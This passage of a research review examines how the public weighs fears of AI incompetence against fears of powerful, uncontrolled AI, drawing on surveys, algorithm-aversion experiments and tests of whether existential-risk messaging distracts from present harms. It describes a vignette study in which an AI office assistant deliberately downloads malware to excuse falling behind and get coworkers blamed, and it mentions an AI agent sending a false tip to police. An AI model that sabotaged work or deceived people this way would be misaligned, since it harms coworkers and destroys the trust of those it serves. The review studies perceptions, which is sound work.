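These open questions provide much less evidence about people who find AI's failures reassuring. Someone who thinks AI is too clumsy to be dangerous would probably rate its risks as low. Pew asked people who rated the risks as low for their reasons, but there were only 119 of them, too few for Pew to analyze. Civiqs left out the small group who said that AI wasn't unsafe.

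Only 6% of adults in Pew's survey rated AI's risks as low or very low, which means few people can have been reassured enough by AI's failures to see little risk in it. More people could be partly reassured, since 26% rated the risks as medium and 11% were unsure. In a separate question, 21% of adults thought people had made AI out to be a bigger deal than it is, and 36% thought the opposite.

Pew also asked 421 people who rated AI's *benefits* as low to explain why. Dependence was again the most common specific reason (27%), and only 3% mentioned AI's mistakes.

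### Reactions to specific failures

People may find it easier to say what could go wrong when they have a particular situation in mind. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) tested this at Carnegie Mellon University in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. They studied generative AI, which produces text or images on request, and chose 12 "failure modes" from a list. Failure modes are recurring ways in which such systems, their makers or their users cause harm. The researchers wrote two short scenarios for each of the 12, drawing many from databases of publicly reported incidents and others from anecdotes.

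The researchers then had eight people trained in responsible AI, seven graduate students and one assistant professor, check the scenarios. Four of them judged each scenario, first choosing the failure modes they thought explained it and then reading the researchers' own explanation. For 21 of the 24 scenarios, at least three of the four agreed with that explanation. The researchers discussed the other three and moved two of them to a different failure mode. The check is weaker because the experts gave their verdicts after reading the researchers' explanation.

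In August 2025, Li and colleagues recruited 960 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read one scenario about an invented chatbot called Waso. Half read only the situation, such as cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, and described something that could go wrong. The other half also read about a failure, such as Waso giving a recipe containing nuts, and judged how likely it was. Everyone then described a possible consequence and said who should deal with the harms of generative AI. Each of the 24 scenarios had two versions, and about 20 people read each version.

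Participants were good at recognizing failures that a user can see. Among answers from those who saw only the situation, 26.7% mentioned hallucination (presenting false information as fact) and 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output. The second category included gibberish and general remarks that AI makes mistakes.

People rarely mentioned choices that developers make before anyone uses the system, such as collecting personal data or copyrighted work without permission, or failing to explain what a product can't do. Non-users mentioned data collection more often than users did, and one of them said that generative AI rests on "the theft of intellectual properties." Li and colleagues suggest that people notice the failures they experience directly. Chatbot users can catch a false date, for example, but they can't see where the training data came from.

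If people rarely think about how a company builds and tests its systems, they may be more likely to blame an incident on the machine than on the company's managers.

Participants also rarely mentioned malicious use, but they were probably aware of it, since it was the second most common concern in the Civiqs survey. Most of the scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the chatbot's user, and people are unlikely to imagine themselves as criminals. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

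### Harm depends on the situation

The same kind of failure led people to expect very different harms. The table shows the harm that participants named most often after reading about the failure in each of four scenarios. Each group had 18 to 21 people.

| Situation | What the chatbot did | Failure mode | Most common harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing questions for a trivia night | Said no African country's name starts with K | Lack of common sense | False beliefs (7 people) |
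| Cooking for a friend with a nut allergy | Gave a recipe containing nuts | Lack of common sense | Bodily injury (17) |
| Asking about rights over a property line | Cited a law that doesn't exist | Hallucination | Legal trouble (17) |
| Asking a "robot veterinarian" about a dog with diarrhea | Recommended putting the dog down | Unclear limits of the product | Loss of life (12) |

People generally named similar harms whether or not they had read about the failure. In the property scenario, 14 people expected legal trouble after reading only the situation. They seem to have judged the danger mainly by what the user was relying on the chatbot for.

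This resembles one way the two fears could combine, since the damage depends on both how often a system goes wrong and how much it controls. One participant who had asked AI for recipes would not do so for a friend with an allergy, because "It could be life and death." The participant could consider the chatbot equally accurate in both cases. By the same reasoning, an error rate that people tolerate at a trivia night would alarm them in a system that runs a power grid. Li and colleagues didn't test anything on that scale, and groups of 20 are too small for precise comparisons.

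None of the 24 scenarios involved an AI agent acting on its own, so none resembles the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. In their coding scheme for failures, the researchers mentioned alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its makers intend, only as an example under "generic AI failure." The study is therefore good evidence of how people think about errors and misuse, but it provides almost no evidence on whether they fear losing control of AI. Because the researchers asked half the participants what could go wrong and told the other half what had gone wrong, the study also can't show how often people would think of failure unprompted.

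The participants' general opinions of AI were much more positive. Before reading a scenario, they explained their view of AI's capabilities, and 54.8% of the answers were entirely positive. One person described AI as "non biased and fact based." The sample was unusual, however, because 93% had used generative AI and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey that Li and colleagues cite. The recruitment notice mentioned generative AI, which probably attracted people interested in it.

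### Who should deal with the harms

Even these mostly enthusiastic users looked to governments and companies more than to individual users to address AI's potential harms. Asked who should address them, 48.9% named governments and regulators, 46.7% named AI companies, 11.6% named the people who use AI, and 7.1% named the general public. Participants could name more than one group, and 29.5% said the responsibility should be shared.

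Some respondents thought companies should act because, as one put it, "They built it." Many saw government as necessary to make companies act. Respondents expected users to check AI's answers and avoid relying on it too much, though some wanted schools or companies to teach people how. Nearly half of this sample named government, whereas people who think mainly about visible errors might have wanted better products and more careful users, with little role for the state.

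The question did not ask what government should do, and the answers included controls on fraud, cleaner energy for data centers and help for people who lose their jobs. Naming government as responsible is therefore weaker evidence than support for a specific rule, such as mandatory safety testing.

### When researchers supply the list

Other studies cover more kinds of harm but give respondents a list. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes an October 2025 survey in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation came first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Giving up more and more control to AI ranked seventh, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at everything) ranked thirteenth. Many neighboring concerns scored too close together to rank reliably, but the top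 three scored clearly higher than superintelligence.

The top three concerns all involve people using AI that works. The list had no item for plain errors such as wrong medical advice, so we can't tell where fear of incompetence would have ranked. The closest item, low-quality AI content, came fourteenth, but people can find bad articles and pictures irritating without thinking AI is unreliable at important tasks.

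In the survey, people who rated one concern highly tended to rate the others highly too. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. This includes low-quality content and superintelligence, the pair closest to the fears of incompetence and overcapability. This is some evidence that the two fears don't cancel each other, since one would expect a negative correlation if they did.

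A single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. It could be a general worry about AI or distrust of the industry. It could also partly reflect how people use rating scales, because some choose high numbers for everything and others prefer the middle. The survey is evidence against the idea that the fears cancel out, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

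Travis M. also tested whether more detail increased concern. About half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each danger, and the others also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence mentioned the possible end of all life on Earth. Average concern was 0.14 points higher in the second group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With about 200 people in each group, the survey could have missed a modest effect.

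Anthropic (2026) commissioned a far larger survey, in which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its opt-in panel in November and December 2025. Respondents picked the harms that worried them personally from a list of 20 and rated how worried they were. The harms picked most often were job loss (64%), people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism worried more people than AI "going rogue."

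No other harm on the list worried a majority, so fewer than half were worried about AI going rogue. That is far below the 73% who told Quinnipiac University Poll in September 2026 that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. The surveys were taken at different times, and the difference in format probably also matters a great deal. Someone choosing which of 20 possible harms worry her personally may skip one she would call concerning if an interviewer asked about it directly.

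Anthropic sells AI systems, and it published these results with a reminder of its own policy proposals, which include mandatory safety testing. Those proposals are supported by the finding that 71% of Americans want government involved in developing and regulating AI. YouGov did the fieldwork, so Anthropic probably didn't influence the answers directly, but a sponsor can still affect which questions are asked and which results get attention. Anthropic also published the unflattering result that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

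Using AI may also reassure some people. In the survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Anthropic suggests that experience may reveal AI's limitations or teach people to work with AI in ways that make their jobs feel safer. People who already felt secure may also have been more willing to use it.

### Interviews by AI

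For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, an AI system interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and asked each one follow-up questions. According to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern*, 27% named AI's errors as a worry, 22% named job displacement and the loss of human autonomy, and about 16% named weaker critical thinking. One user said of the errors, "I lost so many hours of work."

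These users mentioned errors far more often than the people who told Pew why they considered AI's risks to society high, surely partly because they use AI often and were talking about their own lives. Li and colleagues' participants, who were also mostly users, mentioned errors frequently too. The fear of incompetence may therefore come largely from experience, while people who think about society as a whole mention fakes, dependence and loss of control. This is only a plausible interpretation, because the studies differ in many other ways.

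In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to question 1,184 American adults. It asked them to imagine speaking to the leaders of the biggest AI companies and adapted its questions to their answers, asking at most 12. An AI system sorted the conversations into 13 themes. Everyday usefulness came up most often, in 63% of interviews, followed by the accuracy and bias of information. Corporate responsibility came up in 32%, long-term existential risk in 20% and governance in 19%.

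In YouGov's long conversations, 20% of people mentioned existential risk, about twice the share who told Pew that AI might take over. A long conversation gives people more chances to raise a subject, and YouGov's theme was broader, including AI as a weapon and changes in who holds power. YouGov illustrated the theme with a quotation saying only that AI may change society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined. That could express hope or fear, so the 20% doesn't measure how many people fear losing control.

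YouGov notes that its participants chose to talk to an AI interviewer and don't represent the country. People who strongly distrust AI were probably less likely to take part, and those who did may have been more polite about AI than they would have been to a human interviewer.

Despite these problems, interviews like these could show how individuals reconcile the two fears. An interviewer can ask someone who complains about wrong answers whether those mistakes make powerful AI seem more or less dangerous. YouGov's transcripts would show how many people raised both inaccurate information and existential risk, but its published results give only the total for each theme.

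## Experiments on what people conclude from an AI mistake

Psychologists and economists have run experiments in which some people see an AI mistake and others don't, then compared what the two groups think. The systems tested include forecasting formulas, chatbots and government software. Most of these studies measure trust (whether people expect a system to be right) or use (whether they choose to rely on it). Few measure fear of powerful AI, so this research is much better evidence on whether a mistake makes AI seem less capable than on whether it makes AI seem less dangerous.

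### Losing confidence after an error

A driver who arrives late after picking a slow route will usually forgive herself, but she may stop trusting her GPS if it picked the route. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) uses an example like this to introduce five experiments with 2,367 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of admissions officers. They and a statistical model used the same application data to predict how well real business students had done. The researchers randomly split the participants into four groups of about 90. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students alongside the true results, another made its own predictions and saw the results, a third did both, and the last did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for ten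 more students, earning a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was more accurate than the people in all five experiments. But participants who had watched it perform, and seen it make mistakes, had less confidence in it and chose it less often than those who hadn't watched it. This was true even of people who had seen it beat the human. The pattern was the same in an experiment where the alternative was another participant's predictions, so pride in their own judgment doesn't explain the result.

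These people gave up money by overreacting to errors. But the algorithm was a formula for ranking students or American states, and its mistakes hurt nobody. A participant who rejected it may have thought it was useless or expected to do better herself, and neither is a judgment about danger. In the two online experiments, 1,446 people made the choice and 257 left before making it, which could bias the results somewhat if those who left felt differently about the algorithm.

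*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites two more studies in which bad advice reduced reliance on an algorithm more than reliance on a person, and a third in which the difference disappeared when the algorithm could learn. People may therefore forgive a mistake that they expect the next version to fix. That would fit the view that AI makes errors now and will be powerful later.

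*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. They may partly dislike having to accept a machine's mistakes, rather than the mistakes themselves. However, adjusting a forecast gives people little control, and the finding may not apply to AI that they fear they couldn't stop.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, a tendency they call algorithm appreciation. Longoni and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people favor algorithms for numerical estimates. The finding is compatible with that of Dietvorst and colleagues, who tested what happens after people watch an algorithm err. Someone can at first prefer an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's and still stop using the algorithm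 after its first bad mistake.

The type of task matters too. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. Consumers in these studies discounted an algorithm's advice on tasks they considered subjective, even though algorithms often did better than people.

An error can reduce trust only if people notice it. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every practice prediction, but chatbot users rarely get such feedback. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites research from 2026 in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. Outside the laboratory, many errors may cause no aversion, and some of the people who trust AI most may not know how often it misleads them.

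### Judging AI by what people find hard

A pupil who gets an easy question wrong will probably get the hard ones wrong too. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people draw the same inference about AI. They call this habit human projection, the assumption that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI.

They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international mathematics test for schoolchildren and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. But it missed about one in five at every level of difficulty, including questions that almost everyone got right.

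In December 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered certain questions correctly, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person. Estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest questions to 65% on the hardest, although its actual success rate barely changed. People overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

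Participants then estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered one hard question correctly, saw how it had done on a different question, and estimated again. A failure on an easy question reduced their confidence by an estimated 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one, with a plausible range of 1 to 9 points. Difficulty mattered more for successes. A right answer to a hard question raised confidence about 13 points more than a right answer to an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that part of the difference may be because the question people were predicting was itself hard. Still, people may gain more confidence from seeing an AI do something difficult than they lose from seeing it fail at something easy.

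A smaller experiment tested whether people can learn that AI is good at some things and bad at others. Over 60 rounds, 117 participants assigned easy and hard questions to either a human or an AI and saw whether the answer was right. Humans were better at the easy questions and the AI at the hard ones, so the best strategy was to give each the kind it was better at. Of the participants whose AI had a name and typed out its answers as ChatGPT does, 34% ended up giving it both kinds of question, compared with 15% of those who saw the same AI presented as an anonymous black box.

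People who place AI on a single scale of ability would likely make such all-or-nothing choices. But 55% of the first group and 73% of the second learned to split the work correctly. Most people can evidently accept that a machine fails at easy tasks and succeeds at hard ones, at least when they get immediate feedback.

### Strange mistakes

Some mistakes also look stranger than others. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions by finding the closest match in a library of human-checked answers. Sometimes it gives a good answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks for the best brand of car seat, for example, it might explain where in the car to install one, or it might discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

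In the summer of 2024, the researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. Half the participants saw useless answers of the more understandable kind, and the other half saw stranger ones that other parents had rated as equally unhelpful.

Confidence in Dewey fell 80% more in the group that saw strange mistakes. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of this group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Within three weeks, about 6 people in this group (1.3%) had used it, compared with about 15 (3.3%) in the other. Because so few people used it, the difference in choices is better evidence than the difference in use.

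The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police resembles the stranger kind of mistake, since few human witnesses would refer to a description that does not exist. Dreyfuss and Raux's results suggest that such a detail would make people think less of the model's ability. But strange mistakes are hard to predict, and people may find an unpredictable machine more frightening than one that fails in familiar ways. The experiment measured how people judged the AI's ability, but not whether they feared it.

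### How far people generalize from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied generalization across many more subjects. They collected 18,972 examples using questions from 79 tasks, ranging from arithmetic to law. In each example, a participant estimated how likely an unnamed AI model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

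For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers used a program to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. They also trained a small language model to predict these changes and ran it on 10,000 random pairs. On average, the model predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. These figures are predictions rather than counts, but they follow a pattern in the participants' responses.

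Wrong answers may change minds more often because people expect AI to be right. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, the average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, and 43% of all estimates were exactly 100%. A wrong answer to an easy question is therefore more surprising than a right one. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, a right answer to a basic question about color would barely change people's expectations about a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably would change them.

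*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) seems to suggest the opposite. In its experiment, people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that the abilities were not. Perhaps people start with a general impression of how good AI is, apply it to everything, and revise it very little after any one answer. If so, a chatbot's mistake about a television show would do little to change anyone's opinion on whether AI could design a weapon. This would help explain how so many poll respondents can hold both fears, since their evidence for one rarely affects the other.

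People also generalize too much from success. Vafa and colleagues compared eight AI models by how well their answers matched people's expectations. When the researchers penalized overconfidence heavily, as one might for medical advice, GPT-4 came last, although it was the most capable of the eight. It did so because a few good answers led people to expect too much. That reason matters more than the ranking, since the scores differed only slightly (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model).

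Vafa and colleagues studied only single answers and average reactions, and they note that people's expectations may vary and may change as they learn more about AI. Both their study and Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment used models that are now far out of date, so the results are still useful as evidence of how people reason, but not of what AI can do.

### Why an easy mistake is weak evidence

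In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the problem with this kind of reasoning. One of the four mistaken assumptions about AI she lists is that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard." People see, walk and hold conversations without much thought, but engineers found these abilities very difficult to build into machines. Chess and complex mathematics, which people find hard, turned out to be easier for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec attributed this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Perception and movement feel easy because humans inherited a billion years of development in them, while deliberate reasoning evolved recently.

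Mitchell was warning against overconfidence, because a machine that wins at chess may still be far from human intelligence. By the same reasoning, a machine that fails at something a child can do may still be good at something few adults can do. She listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, but chatbots now converse easily. The tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines keep changing, which makes it even harder for the public to know what a particular mistake means.

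Another reason for caution is that competence, what someone is able to do, differs from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Linguists use this distinction to explain why a tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), applies it to AI agents. Dewey had a good answer about car seats in its library but failed to match the question to it. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed a business school exam but couldn't count the letter "r" in "strawberry." Language models process text in chunks that are usually longer than one letter, so counting letters is awkward for them and a poor test of their other abilities.

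Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a strong student misses a very easy question 2% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time. A teacher who thinks a student is equally likely to be strong or weak should, after one miss, lower the chance that the student is strong from 50% to about 5%. Now suppose a strong AI model misses easy questions 18% of the time and a weak one 22%. After one miss, the chance that the model is strong falls only from 50% to 45%.

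A mistake on an easy task is better evidence that an AI will fail at a hard one when the hard task depends on getting many easy things right. If errors are independent, an AI agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. A person who sees an agent misread a simple form therefore has some reason to doubt that it could carry out a long plan. That conclusion can still be wrong, because an agent that checks its work may correct its mistakes.

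Success on a hard task can also mislead people. Mitchell describes systems that pass tests by learning shortcuts, patterns that produce the right answers without the skill the test was meant to measure. So people who judge AI as they would judge a person may underrate it after a silly mistake and overrate it after an impressive result. This habit could strengthen both the fear of incompetence and the fear of overcapability.

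### From one system to the rest

Most AI incidents involve one company's product, but people may hold them against AI in general. Longoni and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants in total. In one of them, people read a news story, based on real events, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate in Kentucky.

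The table shows average ratings in four of the experiments, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Subject and participants | Number of people | Another algorithm will get it wrong | Another person will get it wrong | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, online volunteers | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social Security, sample matched to the U.S. population | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
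| Benefit fraud, people trained or working in technology | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits, online volunteers who also read the usual error rate | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. The difference here was modest but very consistent. A *d* of 0.35 means that about 60% of the time, a randomly chosen person who read about an algorithm would give a higher rating than one who read about a human.

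The first three experiments had no group that rated algorithms or people without reading about a failure, so participants may have expected algorithms to do worse from the start. The fourth addressed this by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate, and it found a larger difference.

Longoni and colleagues think that people generalize more from algorithms because algorithms seem alike. Participants in the fourth experiment rated algorithms as more similar to one another (5.60) than people (4.46), and this statistically accounted for most of the difference in expected failures. In a further experiment, with 403 people, the effect disappeared when the researchers explained that the algorithms had little in common. Participants generalized as much whether they scored high or low on a 16-question test of AI knowledge, and the technology specialists generalized as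 much as everyone else.

Government agencies often buy their systems from different companies or build their own, so people had little reason to generalize in this case. They may have more reason to generalize about chatbots, because many products run on the same few models. Someone who learns that one model invents facts would be wise to check another company's product that uses the same model.

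### Judging all AI by one act of sabotage

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested the effect of deliberate wrongdoing rather than a plain error such as a wrong calculation. Some participants read about an office assistant, either an AI or a human, who deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, which got coworkers into trouble. Others read about an assistant who downloaded ordinary software and did the job properly.

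Everyone then rated the assistant and the group it belonged to on several scales. One scale combined six items about how likely they were to act immorally, including whether they would "do something illegal even if an authority figure told them not to." That item is closer to the fear of losing control of AI than anything in the other experiments, but Manoli and colleagues reported only the combined score.

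| Rated likelihood of acting immorally, from 1 to 7 | After ordinary behavior | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (720 people): chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| First experiment: human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| Second experiment (684 people): AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Second experiment: humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, sabotage by one assistant damaged the reputation of all assistants of the same kind. The damage was greater for chatbots than for humans, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans. One AI's sabotage made people think worse of AIs in general, while one human's sabotage barely changed their opinion of humanity.

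This is the double standard in the paper's title. People changed their opinion of AIs more than their opinion of humans, but even after the sabotage they rated AIs as less likely than humans to act immorally. Their view of AI may have been less settled than their view of humanity, and so easier for a single story to shift. The finding is based on one invented workplace incident, and Manoli and colleagues excluded about 18% of the people recruited for each experiment, mostly for failing to identify whether the assistant was an AI or a human. The experiments didn't test why the judgments spread or how long they lasted.

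Both sets of experiments suggest that people expect other AI systems to share whatever flaw the first failure seemed to reveal. People who see an AI miscalculate expect other systems to miscalculate too, which could increase the fear that AI in general is incompetent. If the AI committed deliberate sabotage, they expect other AIs to be ill-intentioned, which makes the alarming interpretation more natural. An incident at one company could therefore increase either fear about its competitors' products, depending on what happened.

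Manoli and colleagues describe a study in which 513 people blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation for decisions that caused harm. But in another, 248 people read about road accidents and blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, especially when the victim died. People who blame the company for an AI's mistake may conclude that the company can't be trusted with a more powerful system.

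### How a failure could change perceived danger

None of these experiments asked people whether a failure made powerful AI seem more or less dangerous. The answer should depend on how capable they think AI is and how well they think humans control it. A simple hypothetical formula illustrates how these two judgments could interact.

Let perceived danger be *D* = *C* × (1 − *K*), where *C* is perceived capability and *K* is perceived control, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The term 1 − *K* is the share of AI's power that a person thinks nobody controls. Suppose the person starts with *C* = 0.6 and *K* = 0.7, then hears about an AI failure.

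| | Perceived capability (*C*) | Perceived control (*K*) | Perceived danger (*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| If it mainly damages her faith in control | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| If it mainly damages her opinion of AI's ability | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

She thinks less of AI's ability in both cases, but she is more afraid of powerful AI in the first and less afraid in the second. A study that measured only trust or expected accuracy could record a loss of confidence in both cases and miss the difference in fear.

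In general, danger rises if *C*₂ × (1 − *K*₂) is greater than *C*₁ × (1 − *K*₁), where the subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after the failure. This happens when the uncontrolled share, 1 − *K*, grows by a larger factor than capability shrinks. In the first case, the uncontrolled share grows from 0.3 to 0.5, a factor of 1.67, while capability shrinks by a factor of 1.2, so danger rises. In the second, the factors are 1.07 and 1.5, so danger falls.

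The same failure could therefore alarm people who trusted AI's makers and reassure people who never did. If someone's estimate of how well AI is controlled falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the uncontrolled share doubles, so perceived danger rises unless they also cut their estimate of AI's capability by at least half. If the control estimate falls from 0.20 to 0.15, a cut of about 6% in perceived capability offsets it. An experiment could test this by asking people about capability, control and danger separately, before and after they read about an incident.

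The kind of failure should also matter. A plain error mostly affects how capable the AI seems, while an unintended action, or a company's slowness to notice one, mostly affects how well controlled it seems. Some failures, such as an AI agent breaking into a server, could make the AI seem both more capable and less controlled, and both changes would increase the danger.

The formula treats the two judgments as separate, but they may not be. Someone who decides that AI is stupid may also decide that it is easy to control, which would make the reassuring reading stronger than it appears in the table. Messages about how capable future AI will be could also change how people interpret today's mistakes.

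Worry about harm from relying on a faulty system should be a separate term, *E*. A hospital can injure patients with software that is far too weak to escape anyone's control, and the danger depends on how often the software is wrong, how much doctors rely on it and how serious the mistakes are. If the failure in the table's last row raises *E* from 0.10 to 0.20, the woman's total worry, *D* + *E*, rises from 0.28 to 0.33, even though her fear of powerful AI, *D*, falls from 0.18 to 0.13.

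## Experiments on messages about powerful AI

In another group of experiments, researchers give people a message about AI's power or danger, then measure their fears or their views on policy. These experiments provide more direct evidence than studies of trust about how the two fears fit together. If one fear crowds out the other, a message that makes people more afraid of powerful AI should make them worry less about AI's everyday harms.

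### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Critics often say talking about it distracts people from harm AI is already doing. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk and public debate, quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

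*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In this argument, the talk leads to effects such as more hype about AI and more investment in it, and those effects draw attention away from present harms. The paper questions both steps. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and more investment doesn't have to distract from present harms. But the paper accepts that technology executives could create a distraction by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

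Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument that people who are thinking about extinction worry less about bias or misinformation. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

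Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
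| Capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some differences by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two February results and the June increase for existential harm were clearly different from zero. The headlines therefore made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, without consistently making immediate harms seem less serious. In February, the headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm, whereas a distraction would have had the opposite effect.

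The negative result in May is the best evidence for a distraction effect, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in June. The published June figures imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two results is a fall of roughly 0.15 points. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

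*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true." Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones.

The experiments also tested individuals, whereas many critics worry about institutions. A person can become more afraid of one risk without becoming less afraid of another, but parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited budgets, so addressing one risk can leave less for others. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

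Some members of the public seem to weigh extinction against other problems when a question mentions priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined reactions to a statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the group's earlier polling, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities were more important, and they mentioned climate change particularly often. Many of them were therefore more concerned about a problem other than AI.

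Hoes and Gilardi's "immediate harms" also cover more than incompetence. They include biased decisions, job losses and misinformation, and much of the misinformation comes from misuse. The experiments are good evidence that fear of catastrophe can grow without displacing everyday worries about AI in general, but weaker evidence that it doesn't displace worries about AI making errors.

The reassuring interpretation concerns the opposite direction, whether reading about AI's failures changes how much people fear its power. Hoes and Gilardi plotted how every group in the June experiment rated existential risks, including the group that read about immediate harms, but their written results don't compare that group with the control group. Their data are public, so someone could test the difference.

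### When powerful AI might arrive

People who expect AI to make errors now and become powerful later may worry little about powerful AI because it seems far away. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether changing the predicted date affects how much people worry. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes their experiment with 2,440 American adults. One group received no forecast, and the others read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that the survey ran in March 2024 and that the forecasts covered jobs from software engineering to nursing.

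Together, the three forecasts modestly increased concern about technological unemployment, but shorter timelines generally didn't increase it more than longer ones. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that forecast more believable than claims of imminent disruption. The forecasts didn't change support for limiting automation, retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income.

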